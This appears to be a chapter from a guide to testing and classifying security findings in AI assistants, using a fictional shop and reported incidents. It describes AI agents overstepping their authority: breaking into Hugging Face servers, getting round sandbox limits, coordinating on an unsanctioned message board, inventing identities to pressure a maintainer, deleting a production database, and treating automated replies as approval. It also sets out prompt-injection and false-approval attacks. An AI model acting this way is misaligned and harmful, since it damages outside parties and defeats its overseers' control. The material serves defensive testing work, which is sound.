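Suppose a tester asks the assistant for another customer's details, and it replies with a name, a street, an order number and the item ordered. Language models can invent convincing details like these, so the tester should search the order database for them and check the trace to see whether they were in the model's input. If the customer doesn't exist, nothing has leaked, and the reply is at most a model error or a behavioural finding.

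Mixed results are harder to classify. If the model garbled a genuine record, the name and street might be real while the order number is wrong. The person at that address has still lost some privacy, but a tester who checked only the order number would dismiss the leak as an invention.

Facts that are harmless alone can also become sensitive together. Suppose the assistant tells any user when the next delivery to a given postcode is due. This reveals very little in a city, where one postcode covers many homes, but a rural postcode may cover a single farmhouse, and a public directory may name its resident. A stranger can then learn when that person is expecting a parcel, although the shop never disclosed a name.

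Whether this is a compromise depends on how the shop defined confidentiality. If its rule only protects names and addresses, the assistant has followed it, and the tester has found a gap in the rule. If the rule is that nobody can learn about another customer's deliveries from the assistant, the tester can demonstrate a violation. They should compare what a stranger knows with and without the assistant's answer, using only outside information that a stranger could really obtain. Without that comparison, nearly any fact could count as sensitive, since someone may have the outside information that makes it revealing.

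### Testing with marker records

A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting *marker records*, which are invented records that each contain a distinctive detail found nowhere else. If that detail reaches someone who shouldn't see it, the tester knows where it came from. The test itself puts no real customer's data at risk. If the detail is a random code of 12 letters and digits, there are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ possible values, so the chance that a model would invent the right one is negligible.

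The tester creates two customer accounts and gives one of them an order containing the marker. They search the system to confirm that the marker is nowhere else and wait until the index includes the order. They then log in to the other account and ask ordinary questions. The questions must not contain the marker, because the model could repeat it from them. Separate markers in the system prompt, an attached file and a staff note show which source leaked.

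After the chat, the tester can also search the traces, caches and analytics databases for copies of each marker and list who has access to them. This often reveals more than the assistant's replies, since a trace may contain the complete order even when the reply mentions only a delivery date.

The model may leave out a random code when it summarises an order, and the tester would then miss the leak. An unusual delivery note, such as "leave it behind the blue canoe", is more likely to appear in the summary, so a good marker record contains both. The tester should use new markers for each round, because a cache might return an old one, and delete them all at the end.

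### Working through F4

The attacker in F4 can be anyone with an ordinary customer account. The tester creates accounts for Anna and Ben, each with an order for a kettle, and adds a marker code and the note about the canoe to Anna's order. Logged in as Ben, the tester opens 20 new chats and asks in each whether the kettle has been sent. The trace shows Anna's order in the model's input in all 20 chats, and the reply mentions her canoe or her code in 12.

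Both numbers belong in the finding. The first measures how often the access check fails, and the second measures how often Ben learns something as a result. A cautious model might lower the second to zero while the first stayed at 20.

The tester still has to rule out other channels. The trace should show that the model ran each time, which excludes a cached answer, and that Ben's saved memory contained nothing about Anna. It should also show the search that fetched her order. In this case, the leak occurred because the search doesn't filter by customer.

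F4 is a confidentiality compromise because the assistant disclosed Anna's order to Ben, who had no right to see it. It is not a control-plane, integrity or agency compromise, because the tester changed no settings, the stored order is intact, and the assistant took no action beyond answering. It is not a behavioural compromise either, because the model accurately summarised what retrieval supplied.

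The finding might read, "A customer who asks about their own order can receive details of another customer's order." The evidence should include the two test accounts, the question, the marker, the relevant parts of the trace and the two counts. If real customers' orders also appeared during the test, the tester should stop, tell the shop and leave those details out of the report, because including them would create another copy that everyone with access to the report could read.

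The team that maintains the retrieval code should pass the customer's identity from the login to the order database, which should return only that customer's rows. Telling the model to keep orders private is not enough, because the search would still fetch other customers' orders. After the fix, the tester can repeat the chats with new markers, check the trace as well as the replies, and confirm that Ben can still find his own kettle order. They should also test the mobile app and the email assistant if these run their own searches.

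The shop also has to deal with orders that leaked before the repair. It can search old traces for chats that retrieved an order belonging to someone other than the logged-in customer, then read the replies to find out what each customer saw. It should delete any cached answers that contain another customer's order. The traces hold the same private details, so the shop should limit who can open them during the search and delete them once it knows whom to tell.

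## Agency compromise: when an agent acts without authority

In F4, the shop's assistant leaked an order just by answering a question. It can also update tickets and pay refunds, and each of those actions should be authorised by someone entitled to approve it. Acting without that authorisation is an agency compromise. To recognise one, a tester has to distinguish between what the agent can do, what its credentials permit, and what its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, has authorised.

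### Capability, permission and authorisation

*Capability* is what the agent can do with its tools and its model's skill. *Permission* is what other software lets it do with the credentials it holds. *Authorisation* is approval from someone entitled to give it. Software enforces permissions, but an authorisation may exist only in a policy document, an email or a manager's spoken instruction.

| What the assistant does | Capable | Permitted | Authorised | Result |
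|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up a customer's own order for her | Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal work |
| Pays a refund that nobody approved | Yes | Yes | No | Agency compromise |
| Breaks into a supplier's server to check stock | Yes | No | No | Agency compromise |
| Tries to pay a £900 refund that a manager approved, but the tool stops at £500 | Yes | No | Yes | Failed task, no compromise |

Great capability alone is not a compromise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no attack path planted in it, and assigned models to gain administrative control of its research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models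 started without credentials for the network's domains, but they had authority to attack it because AISI owned the network and had set the task. A router fault gave them a better starting position than AISI intended, which weakens the result as a measure of their skill but doesn't make the attack unauthorised.

Working credentials don't prove authorisation either. OpenAI gave agents in its research environment a shared login to Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, so they could install what they needed. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes how agents also used the login to leave notes for one another. The login let them do this without exploiting any flaw, but OpenAI had not authorised it.

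The authority also has to cover whatever the action affects. A shop manager can authorise the assistant to issue a refund from the shop's account, but not to enter a supplier's server.

### The confused deputy and excessive agency

Norm Hardy described an early version of the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Customers of a computer company could run its compiler and name a file to receive the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

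Allahbakhsh and colleagues apply this pattern to AI agents. The agent is the deputy. It has legitimate access to tools and files, and an attacker's text influences how it uses them, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a credential. In the shop, a customer can't call the refund tool, but the assistant can, and the tool checks only the assistant's credential.

Hardy's remedy was to require the customer to give the compiler both a file's name and the right to write to it. The compiler would then have used the customer's right, which didn't cover the billing file. An AI agent is harder to protect because an attacker may influence both the action it chooses and the target. The remedy can still work if ordinary code checks the right and the model can't create one.

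OWASP uses the term *excessive agency* for a related problem, and divides it into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to read help articles. If it installs a tool that can also delete them, the assistant has excessive functionality. If the tool can only read articles but logs in with an account that is also allowed to delete them, the assistant has excessive permissions. If the assistant's job includes deleting articles but it does so without anyone confirming the deletion, it has excessive autonomy.

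This division is useful for deciding what to remove, but it describes how the owner set up the agent rather than what the agent did. An agent could have far too many tools and never misuse them, or be tightly limited and still pay a refund that nobody approved.

### What causes an unauthorised action

An attacker may redirect the agent, for example with an instruction hidden in a ticket comment. The deployment may also give the agent too much authority. If a developer connects the refund tool but forgets the approval step, an honest customer's request can produce an unauthorised payment. The agent may also exceed its task on its own initiative. If a manager asks it to reduce the ticket backlog, it might delete tickets that customers are still waiting on.

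These causes often occur together, since an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. The tester should record each cause that the evidence supports, because they need different fixes.

In a case at Irregular, a company that runs security tests on AI models, a model acted without authority mainly because of how it was deployed. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular asked OpenAI's models to find hidden information in a simulated environment and told them they had no internet access. Irregular had connected the environment to the internet by mistake, and the fictional target had the same name as a real domain. A model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used credentials it found to operate the site.

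This was an agency compromise because the website's owner had not authorised the model's actions, and Irregular couldn't authorise them on the owner's behalf. The model's mistake affects the repair but not the classification. Training a model to respect limits would help little if its instructions appeared to name the site as its target. Irregular needed to disconnect the environment and choose a name that nobody owned.

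### AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their testing systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents in a routine evaluation had acted against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour.

The evaluation compared two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, though some had limited real-world effects.

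AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure what the models could do without them. Neither condition reflects how the public gets these models.

According to OpenAI, the prompt told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. It listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope, but it didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. In some runs, the prompt also contained a mistake that led the agent to conclude wrongly that it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions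 they needed.

Willison (2026) writes that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. But it found no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs, so those conditions did not make the behaviour inevitable.

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. Because the actions were not independent, ten runs in 122 is a poor estimate of how often a new, separate run would go wrong. AISI also can't say when the agents treated the targets as real in their reasoning, or how far they treated them as part of a fictional test.

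### The breach of Hugging Face

The July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, was much larger, and it succeeded. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit software flaws to retrieve a flag. It had reduced the models' safeguards but intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around both restrictions. An internal research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part.

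Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained production credentials and limited internal data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

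OpenAI and METR explain the incident somewhat differently. OpenAI considers the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked. Agents could already produce the correct flag, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

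Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. This suggests a fix that has little to do with network security, which is to let agents report that they can't finish a task and to score that answer fairly.

A finding belongs in this class if the agent acted without authority, whether or not it acted with malice. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be true, but it would not change the classification. In its written reasoning, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", and METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

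Agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover those systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. If an agent obeys a message like that, the message is a prompt injection, even though no human attacker wrote it.

One reason for caution is that OpenAI controlled most of the evidence about the intrusion. METR's investigators could read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Out-Law, a legal news service, mentions commentators who wondered whether the AI companies had staged such incidents to show off their models. That is a weaker reason for caution, because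 it is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face disclosing the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted its part.

### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

After these incidents, and before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would behave similarly. Language models simulated the whole environment, so no action reached a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI prompted Astra to complete a cyber evaluation and again switched off the cyber classifiers.

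Astra carried out a complete *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The targets were outside the scope of the test. AISI then narrowed the instructions to named local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

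Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's safety overview is more favourable and describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

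Both results could be right, because an ordinary coding task rarely gives an agent a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents in which agents had done so. Completing an attack also takes skill, so part of Astra's higher rate may reflect greater ability. Ability probably does not explain all of the difference, because AISI found a higher rate of unsanctioned activity in general.

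AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation, but that the model might still attempt the same actions outside one. The 29.2 per cent figure applies to these scenarios with the classifiers off, so it doesn't measure the chance that the shop's own assistant will attack somebody.

### Whether unprompted action is a security finding

An agent's unprompted action is arguably not a security finding. Allahbakhsh and colleagues' proposed definition of penetration requires an adversary with a feasible way to influence the system. If nobody influenced the agent, the result is a model failure, however bad its consequences. This view has practical advantages. The people who can train a model to stop at the limits of its task are usually not the people who repair servers. Companies also don't normally treat an employee's honest mistake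 as an attack, and a security team that had to investigate every mistake by an AI agent might have little time for anything else.

The paper is not entirely consistent on this point. Its abstract lists "agentic misalignment" among the adversarial pathways the definition covers, but a misaligned agent may not need an adversary.

The case for counting such actions is clearest from Hugging Face's side. An intruder used exposed credentials, exploited flaws in the company's software and copied private code. Hugging Face had to respond as it would to any other intruder, and the lack of a human attacker at OpenAI didn't reduce its losses. OpenAI also responded with ordinary security measures, including stronger isolation and tighter internet restrictions, along with changes to training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (a model behaving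 as its developers intend) as of security.

On balance, an agent's unprompted action belongs in the report if it exceeded a limit on the agent's authority that existed before the test. The tester should record that no adversary was involved, so that readers don't mistake the result for a penetration. Poor decisions within the agent's authority remain model errors. For example, if a shop lets its assistant close tickets that it judges resolved, closing one too early is a matter for the quality team, but deleting the customer's account to get rid of the ticket is a security finding.

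Counting an agent's unprompted actions as findings makes "finding" broader than "penetration". A company that pays testers only for attacks can reasonably list unprompted actions separately, but it still needs to assign someone to fix them.

### Vague orders, misled approvers and blocked attempts

Suppose a supervisor tells the assistant to "make this customer happy", and it refunds £40. If the supervisor is allowed to approve refunds and the shop often gives them in such cases, the instruction arguably authorises the refund. But the instruction isn't enough if the shop's policy requires a supervisor to approve the particular order and amount. If there is no policy, the tester should report its absence as a weakness instead of making up a rule afterwards and saying the assistant broke it.

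Vague instructions matter less when the principal couldn't have authorised the action anyway. AISI set no rules for internet use, but that didn't authorise an attack on a stranger's software project, because AISI had no authority over that project. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's other actions, such as registering accounts with outside services, are harder to classify. OpenAI says AISI counted Sol's actions as unsanctioned because they involved real services outside the range and the task didn't require them. But an agent with open internet access and no rules for using it could plausibly treat signing up for a service as allowed.

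An approval can also rest on false information. Suppose an attacker gets the assistant to tell a supervisor that a parcel never arrived, and the supervisor approves the refund. This is a behavioural compromise because the supervisor had authority and used it. The same was true of the analyst who closed an alert because of a misleading summary. However, the approval covers only what the supervisor agreed to. If the screen showed £40 and the assistant paid £400, nobody authorised the larger payment, and the finding is an agency compromise. An automated reply like the one Astra received counts as an approval only if the owner has given the program that sent it authority to approve.

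When a control blocks an attempt, the tester must identify which actions the agent had already taken. If the assistant requests an unauthorised refund and the payment code rejects the request, no money has moved and the shop's refund rule has been enforced. The tester should record a susceptibility and note which control stopped it. In the AISI case, the maintainer kept the malicious code out of the project, but the agent had already created false identities and used them on a real person. Those actions were agency compromises even though the attack failed. AISI warns that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier, so a blocked attempt can still justify urgent repairs.

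If an agent has a permission that it doesn't need and has never used, the tester should report a weakness, not a compromise. Suppose the assistant's credential lets it cancel orders, but it has no reason to and never has. OWASP's scheme would count this as excessive agency, and the tester should treat it like an open interface that nobody has entered. It is usually easy to fix, because removing the permission shouldn't interrupt any work. The tester can also try to induce a cancellation on a copy of the system, and if that works, the finding becomes an agency compromise.

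### Working through F5

The shop's policy is to refund a customer only after the warehouse has logged the returned item or a supervisor has approved the payment. The attacker in F5 can be any customer with a genuine order. The tester uses a copy of the system that has the live settings but handles no real money. The tester orders a kettle and does not return it.

In 40 new chats, the tester writes that a supervisor has already agreed by telephone to a refund. The assistant pays in six of them. In another 40 chats, the tester asks for a refund without mentioning a supervisor, and the assistant never pays. This suggests that the false claim caused the six refunds.

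The tester also tries 40 chats in which the customer complains about a late parcel but doesn't ask for money. The assistant pays a refund in one of them. Nobody redirected it, so this belongs in a separate entry as an unprompted action. One payment shows this can happen, but the tester would need many more chats to estimate how often it does.

To establish F5, the tester must show that the payment happened, that the assistant caused it and that nobody had authorised it. The payment record shows the refund, and the orchestration log shows that the model requested it, which rules out a payment by an employee. Proving that nobody authorised it takes more work. The tester searches the approval log and the warehouse records for the order, then asks the supervisors whether they ever approve refunds another way, such as by email.

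The tester still has to rule out other classes. They compare the settings with the last approved version, because if someone had removed the approval step through the administration page, the underlying finding would be a control-plane compromise. They also check whether anyone changed the ticket's status to "approved", which would be an integrity compromise. If the assistant had only promised a refund, the finding would be behavioural. In F5, the settings and records are unchanged and the money has left the test account, so the finding is an agency compromise.

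The finding might read, "A customer can get the assistant to pay a refund that neither a supervisor nor the returns rule has authorised. The attack succeeded in 6 of 40 trials." The evidence should include the shop's policy, the exact message, the refund requests in the log, the payment records and the searches that found no approval.

The assistant in F5 is a confused deputy, and Hardy's remedy suggests a fix. When a supervisor approves a refund, the approval screen should create a single-use code for that order and amount. When the warehouse logs a return, its software should do the same. The refund tool should pay only if it receives a valid code, and the model should have no way to create one. Telling the assistant never to pay without approval may reduce unauthorised refunds, but the tool would still accept any request the model made.

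The shop could go further and replace the refund tool with one that only asks a supervisor to approve the payment. The approval screen should then show the order and delivery records themselves, because a supervisor who sees only the assistant's summary may approve a refund for a false reason. A daily limit on refunds would reduce the loss if the other controls failed.

After the repair, the tester should resend the original message and reworded versions of it, then try using one order's code on another order and changing the amount after approval. They should also repeat the late-parcel chats and confirm that a customer who has returned a kettle still gets a refund. Meanwhile, the shop should compare past refunds with its approval and warehouse records. It shouldn't assume that every customer who received an unauthorised refund was dishonest, since the assistant may have paid some who only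 complained about a late parcel.

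## Assigning a finding that fits several classes or none

F1 to F5 have one class each because the tester stopped after showing a single loss, but a real attacker can keep going. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a year of tests in which the company's red team attacked working AI agents. The team often combined failures. For example, it planted an instruction in outside content, and the agent saved the instruction to memory and carried it into later sessions. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of the agent's own design, which the team could often get just by asking. Several classes may fit such an attack, and the tester has to decide which to put first.

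### Four questions, in order

The tester first lists the effects they demonstrated, in the order they happened, and leaves out effects that might have followed. The tester then works through four questions.

1. Which properties did the owner lose? The tester matches each effect with a property that the owner meant to preserve. If nothing matches, the result is a weakness, a susceptibility or a model error, and it gets no class.
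2. What was the last effect the tester demonstrated? The property lost at that point gives the primary class. Earlier losses become secondary labels.
3. What persists? An unauthorised change that outlasts the session adds a label for integrity compromise, or for control-plane compromise if it altered a setting.
4. Whose authority did each step exceed? An action that an AI agent took without authority counts as agency compromise. If a person with authority took the step because of false information, the finding ends with the false information, and the person's decision is a consequence.

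A finding that fits several classes takes its primary class from the last thing to go wrong. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant to remember that his account has lifetime returns, which is false, and the assistant saves the note. A week later he opens a new chat and asks for a refund on a worn-out kettle, and the assistant pays without anyone's approval. The unapproved refund came last, so the primary class is agency compromise. The false note is still in memory, so the finding also gets a label for integrity compromise. If a supervisor had read the note and approved the refund, the primary class would be integrity compromise, because the false note would have been the last thing to go wrong.

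Undoing the damage doesn't change the class. If the shop gets its money back, the assistant has still paid a refund that nobody approved. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, which updates the company's framework, has a similar rule, under which a verified rollback may clear a label that depends on the outcome, but the authorisation violation stays on record.

When a finding is classified by its last effect, its class depends on how far the tester went. A tester who stopped once the note was in memory would report an integrity compromise, while a colleague who continued would report an agency compromise from the same flaw. A shop comparing this year's report with last year's could mistake the difference for a change in its system. The record therefore needs a separate field for the underlying weakness, which is the same wherever the tester stops.

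### One altered article, two losses

In F3, a warehouse account could rewrite help articles. Suppose the tester takes this further on the copy of the shop's system that handles no real money. From the warehouse account, they hide an instruction in the gift-wrapping article for the assistant to refund the customer's latest order and quote the most recent order for the same product. The tester then logs in as Ben and asks about gift wrapping in 30 new chats. The assistant refunds Ben in nine of them and quotes Anna's order in 12. It does both in five, so 16 of the 30 chats end in at least one loss. Neither happens with the original article in place.

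The shop has lost control of its articles, its refunds and its order records. The hidden line also steered the model, but the tester does not add the behavioural compromise label when a more specific class applies. The tester records indirect prompt injection as the technique.

The shop could report this chain in three ways.

| How the shop reports it | What it counts | Who gets it first | What may stay broken |
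|---|---|---|---|
| One finding under its worst effect | One agency compromise | The team that runs the refund tool | Warehouse staff can still edit articles, and the search still fetches strangers' orders |
| One finding under its root cause | One integrity compromise | The team that runs the help site | Text from another source can still cause refunds and leaks |
| One finding with a primary class and secondary labels | One agency compromise, also labelled integrity and confidentiality | The refund team, which passes tasks to the other two | Whatever the refund team forgets to pass on |

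Reporting only the worst effect gets a manager's attention, but it leaves out two of the three losses. The shop also has to decide whether a £40 refund is worse than a stranger learning Anna's address.

Investigators can also disagree about the root cause, even though it sounds more objective. The help-site team might blame the refund tool for paying without approval. The refund team might blame the missing role check on articles, and both might blame the model for following an instruction in a help article. The role check would stop this attack, but not one that put the same instruction in a ticket comment, which any customer can write.

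Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that one finding may need controls at several layers, and they name four. In the shop, a resource control would be the role check on articles, and an influence control would filter the text that retrieval supplies. A behavioural control would make the refund tool reject any request without an approval code. For an objective control, someone would compare each day's refunds with the approvals. The order search would still need its customer filter, which is another resource control. If a report gives the finding only one class, it is easy to assign the work for one control and forget the others.

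The third way is the best of the three, but it needs a tie-break here because the chain ends in both a refund and a disclosure. The shop should decide before the test which property takes priority in such cases. A shop might put payments first, though a hospital would probably choose patients' records. If the shop chooses payments, the finding might read, "A warehouse account can plant text in a help article that makes the assistant pay refunds and reveal other customers' orders." Its primary class is agency compromise, with secondary labels for integrity and confidentiality.

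If the shop counts secondary labels in its totals, this one chain counts as three compromises. The summary should count each finding once, under its primary class, and give the number of labels separately. The chain also relies on weaknesses that F3, F4 and F5 already describe, so its entry should refer to them instead of duplicating their repair tasks. It should still have its own entry, because the separate findings don't show that a warehouse employee could cause refunds and leaks without opening the chat window.

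The later steps of a chain need their own retest. Once the help site checks roles, the original attack fails at its first step, so repeating it doesn't test the refund tool or the order search. The tester should ask an editor to add the hidden line to a test article, and should then run the remaining steps. The finding can close when the warehouse account can no longer edit the article and the hidden line causes neither a refund nor a leak, even when an editor adds it.

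### Where the classes overlap

The five class names describe different kinds of things, so one finding can fit several classes. "Control plane" is a location, "behaviour" is a mechanism, integrity and confidentiality are properties, and agency concerns who had authority to act. Defining control-plane compromise as the loss of the owner's exclusive authority makes the classes more consistent, but some events still meet two definitions.

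An AI agent that changes stored data is the hardest of these cases to classify, because its action and the change are a single event. Cisco describes a coding agent that deleted a live production database in July 2025, after people had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The deletion was both an unauthorised action by an agent and an unauthorised change to data. Whether the agent was authorised to act can decide which class is primary. Nobody had authorised this agent to delete anything, so the primary class is agency compromise and integrity compromise is a secondary label. The assistant that saved the note about lifetime returns was allowed to save notes, so the saved note on its own is only an integrity compromise.

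If an agent emails Anna's order to a stranger, the disclosure follows the action. The primary class is then confidentiality compromise, and agency compromise is secondary if nobody had authorised the email.

Categories in larger taxonomies also overlap. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, numbered AI 100-2, lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse in its index for generative AI. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, complain that such overlaps make the taxonomy less useful to practitioners. They note that model poisoning has three identifiers, and that two other entries describe identical attacks under different objectives. But the repetition lets a reader who cares only about privacy find every relevant attack in one place.

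Cisco's framework places each technique under a single objective, although the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* acknowledges that a technique often supports several. The first version had separate objectives for jailbreaks and for goal hijacking, which included prompt injection. Cisco has since merged them because it expected that five researchers would disagree on how to classify the hardest attacks, and it found that detectors became less reliable when they had to separate such similar categories. The merged objective still records where the input came from, so Cisco lost little detail.

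### Availability, runaway cost and harmful content

Some harmful results affect a property that none of the five classes covers well, and availability is the clearest example. AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) describes *sponge examples*, inputs crafted to make a model respond slowly and use more energy. It also lists attacks in which text planted in reference data makes a model refuse requests it should answer.

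The five classes cover some attacks on availability. If a planted product review makes the shop's assistant refuse every question about returns, the attacker has steered the model and the system has failed its purpose, so the finding is a behavioural compromise. A sponge example could also be a behavioural compromise if the shop had set an objective for response times. But if an attacker overloads the server with a million ordinary questions, the assistant stops answering without the attacker having steered the model, so the finding fits none of the five classes.

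Runaway cost is similar, except that the assistant may keep working. Suppose a customer's message makes the assistant repeat a search 200 times, at 2p a search. One message costs the shop £4, and 5,000 such messages cost £20,000. No data has changed or leaked, and the assistant was allowed to search. The shop could call this an agency compromise if it had set a spending limit for each chat, but without a limit the label would fit poorly. OWASP's 2025 list calls the problem unbounded consumption. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) pairs that entry with "Denial of AI Service" in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

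Harmful content, such as racist abuse, is a behavioural compromise if a customer provokes the shop's model into producing it and the shop has an objective against it. The same abuse in reply to an innocent question is only a model error. It could still hurt a customer, so the shop should send it to whoever handles safety, perhaps ahead of every security finding in the report.

A tester should not force a finding that fits no class into the nearest one. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) sort thousands of incidents into OWASP's categories, label those that fit none "out of scope", and count that label as a correct classification. The shop's report can likewise have an "other" entry, as long as the tester writes down which property the shop lost. If "other" fills up with similar findings, the shop has a reason to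 add a class.

### More classes or more tags

Availability is the strongest candidate for a sixth class. NIST and AISI Japan both treat it as a main category, and the people who keep the servers running are usually not the ones who maintain the assistant's answers. The repairs, such as rate limits, spending limits and spare capacity, differ too. The class could also cover runaway cost, because in both problems an attacker uses up something the owner pays for.

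But each new class has to be separated from the existing ones. The planted review that makes the assistant refuse questions is now simply behavioural, and a sixth class would create a dispute over where it belongs. A class for harmful content would overlap almost completely with behavioural compromise.

The alternative is to use *tags*, separate labels for separate facts about a finding. Pispa and Halunen propose something close to this in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (2024). They record the phase in which the vulnerability arises (development, training or deployment), the attributes it damages, such as privacy or safety, and its effect on a seven-step scale, from a system that works correctly to one that an attacker directs outside its intended limits. A tester can record both a location and a loss because each has its own field.

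Software advisories show why separate fields help. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 100 GitHub advisories and compared each one's entry in CWE, a catalogue of software weakness types, with OWASP's categories for language-model applications. In one case, the CWE entry correctly described a flaw that let an attacker run code through a text template, but didn't show that the attack could travel through prompts and model-generated text. Programmers need to know about the flaw, and assistant designers about the route. Shifat and colleagues gave 37 per cent of the advisories more than one OWASP label, so findings that fit several categories are common.

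Tags have drawbacks too. With six fields and five options in each, a tester could describe a finding in 15,625 ways, and a manager can't plan a budget around that many groups. People also skip optional fields. Cisco found that human labellers tended to give a conversation one label even when several applied.

Some of this work can be automated. In *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, Gautam describes how HackerOne now maps each accepted finding to several outside frameworks, so that auditors don't have to do it in spreadsheets. HackerOne sells this service, and Gautam gives no figures for the accuracy of the mappings.

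For a small company, one required class and a few tags per finding are probably enough. Each finding counts towards the total for its class. The tags can record the technique, the underlying weakness, whether an adversary was involved and whether the result includes harmful content. A company with many AI systems may want to add availability as a sixth class, because it will have enough availability findings to count separately.

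### How other schemes sort the same findings

MITRE ATLAS is organised by the attacker's methods. Kiribuchi and colleagues explain that it groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and links them to documented attacks. This makes it good for planning a test but less suitable for classifying the results, because one vulnerability may allow several attacks. Pispa and Halunen make the same objection and add that its entries are so detailed that readers can't easily see which parts of a system are vulnerable.

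AISI Japan's map is closest to the reasoning behind the five classes. It separates attack methods from their effects, linking 12 types of attack on four surfaces (training, model, input and output) to impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability. It links prompt injection to all three impacts. The map excludes model theft through a flaw in a network device because that attack doesn't interfere with the model's training, inputs or outputs. F1 would probably be outside its scope for the same reason.

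OWASP's lists instead tell developers which risks to deal with first, so the lists can include both techniques, such as prompt injection, and losses, such as the disclosure of sensitive information. According to Lambros and Wilson, the 2026 list for language-model applications gives three-quarters of the weight to practitioners' votes in a survey and one-quarter to incident data. About 29 people answered the survey. OWASP also publishes a separate list for AI agents.

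| Scheme | What it sorts by | What the five classes add | What the five classes lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, for NIST | Type of AI system, stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | A place for agents that exceed their authority with no attacker involved | Availability, misuse and the life-cycle stage |
| AISI Japan | Attack surface and method, linked to impacts | Ordinary break-ins such as F1 | Availability, and the links from methods to impacts |
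| Microsoft's agent failure modes | The way in which an agent fails | One class for the same loss, however it came about | Detail about failures between agents or over a long session |
| OWASP's lists | Risks that practitioners consider important | A rule for choosing between overlapping entries | Supply-chain risk, runaway cost and a widely known vocabulary |
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's tactics and techniques | What the owner lost | The steps of the attack |
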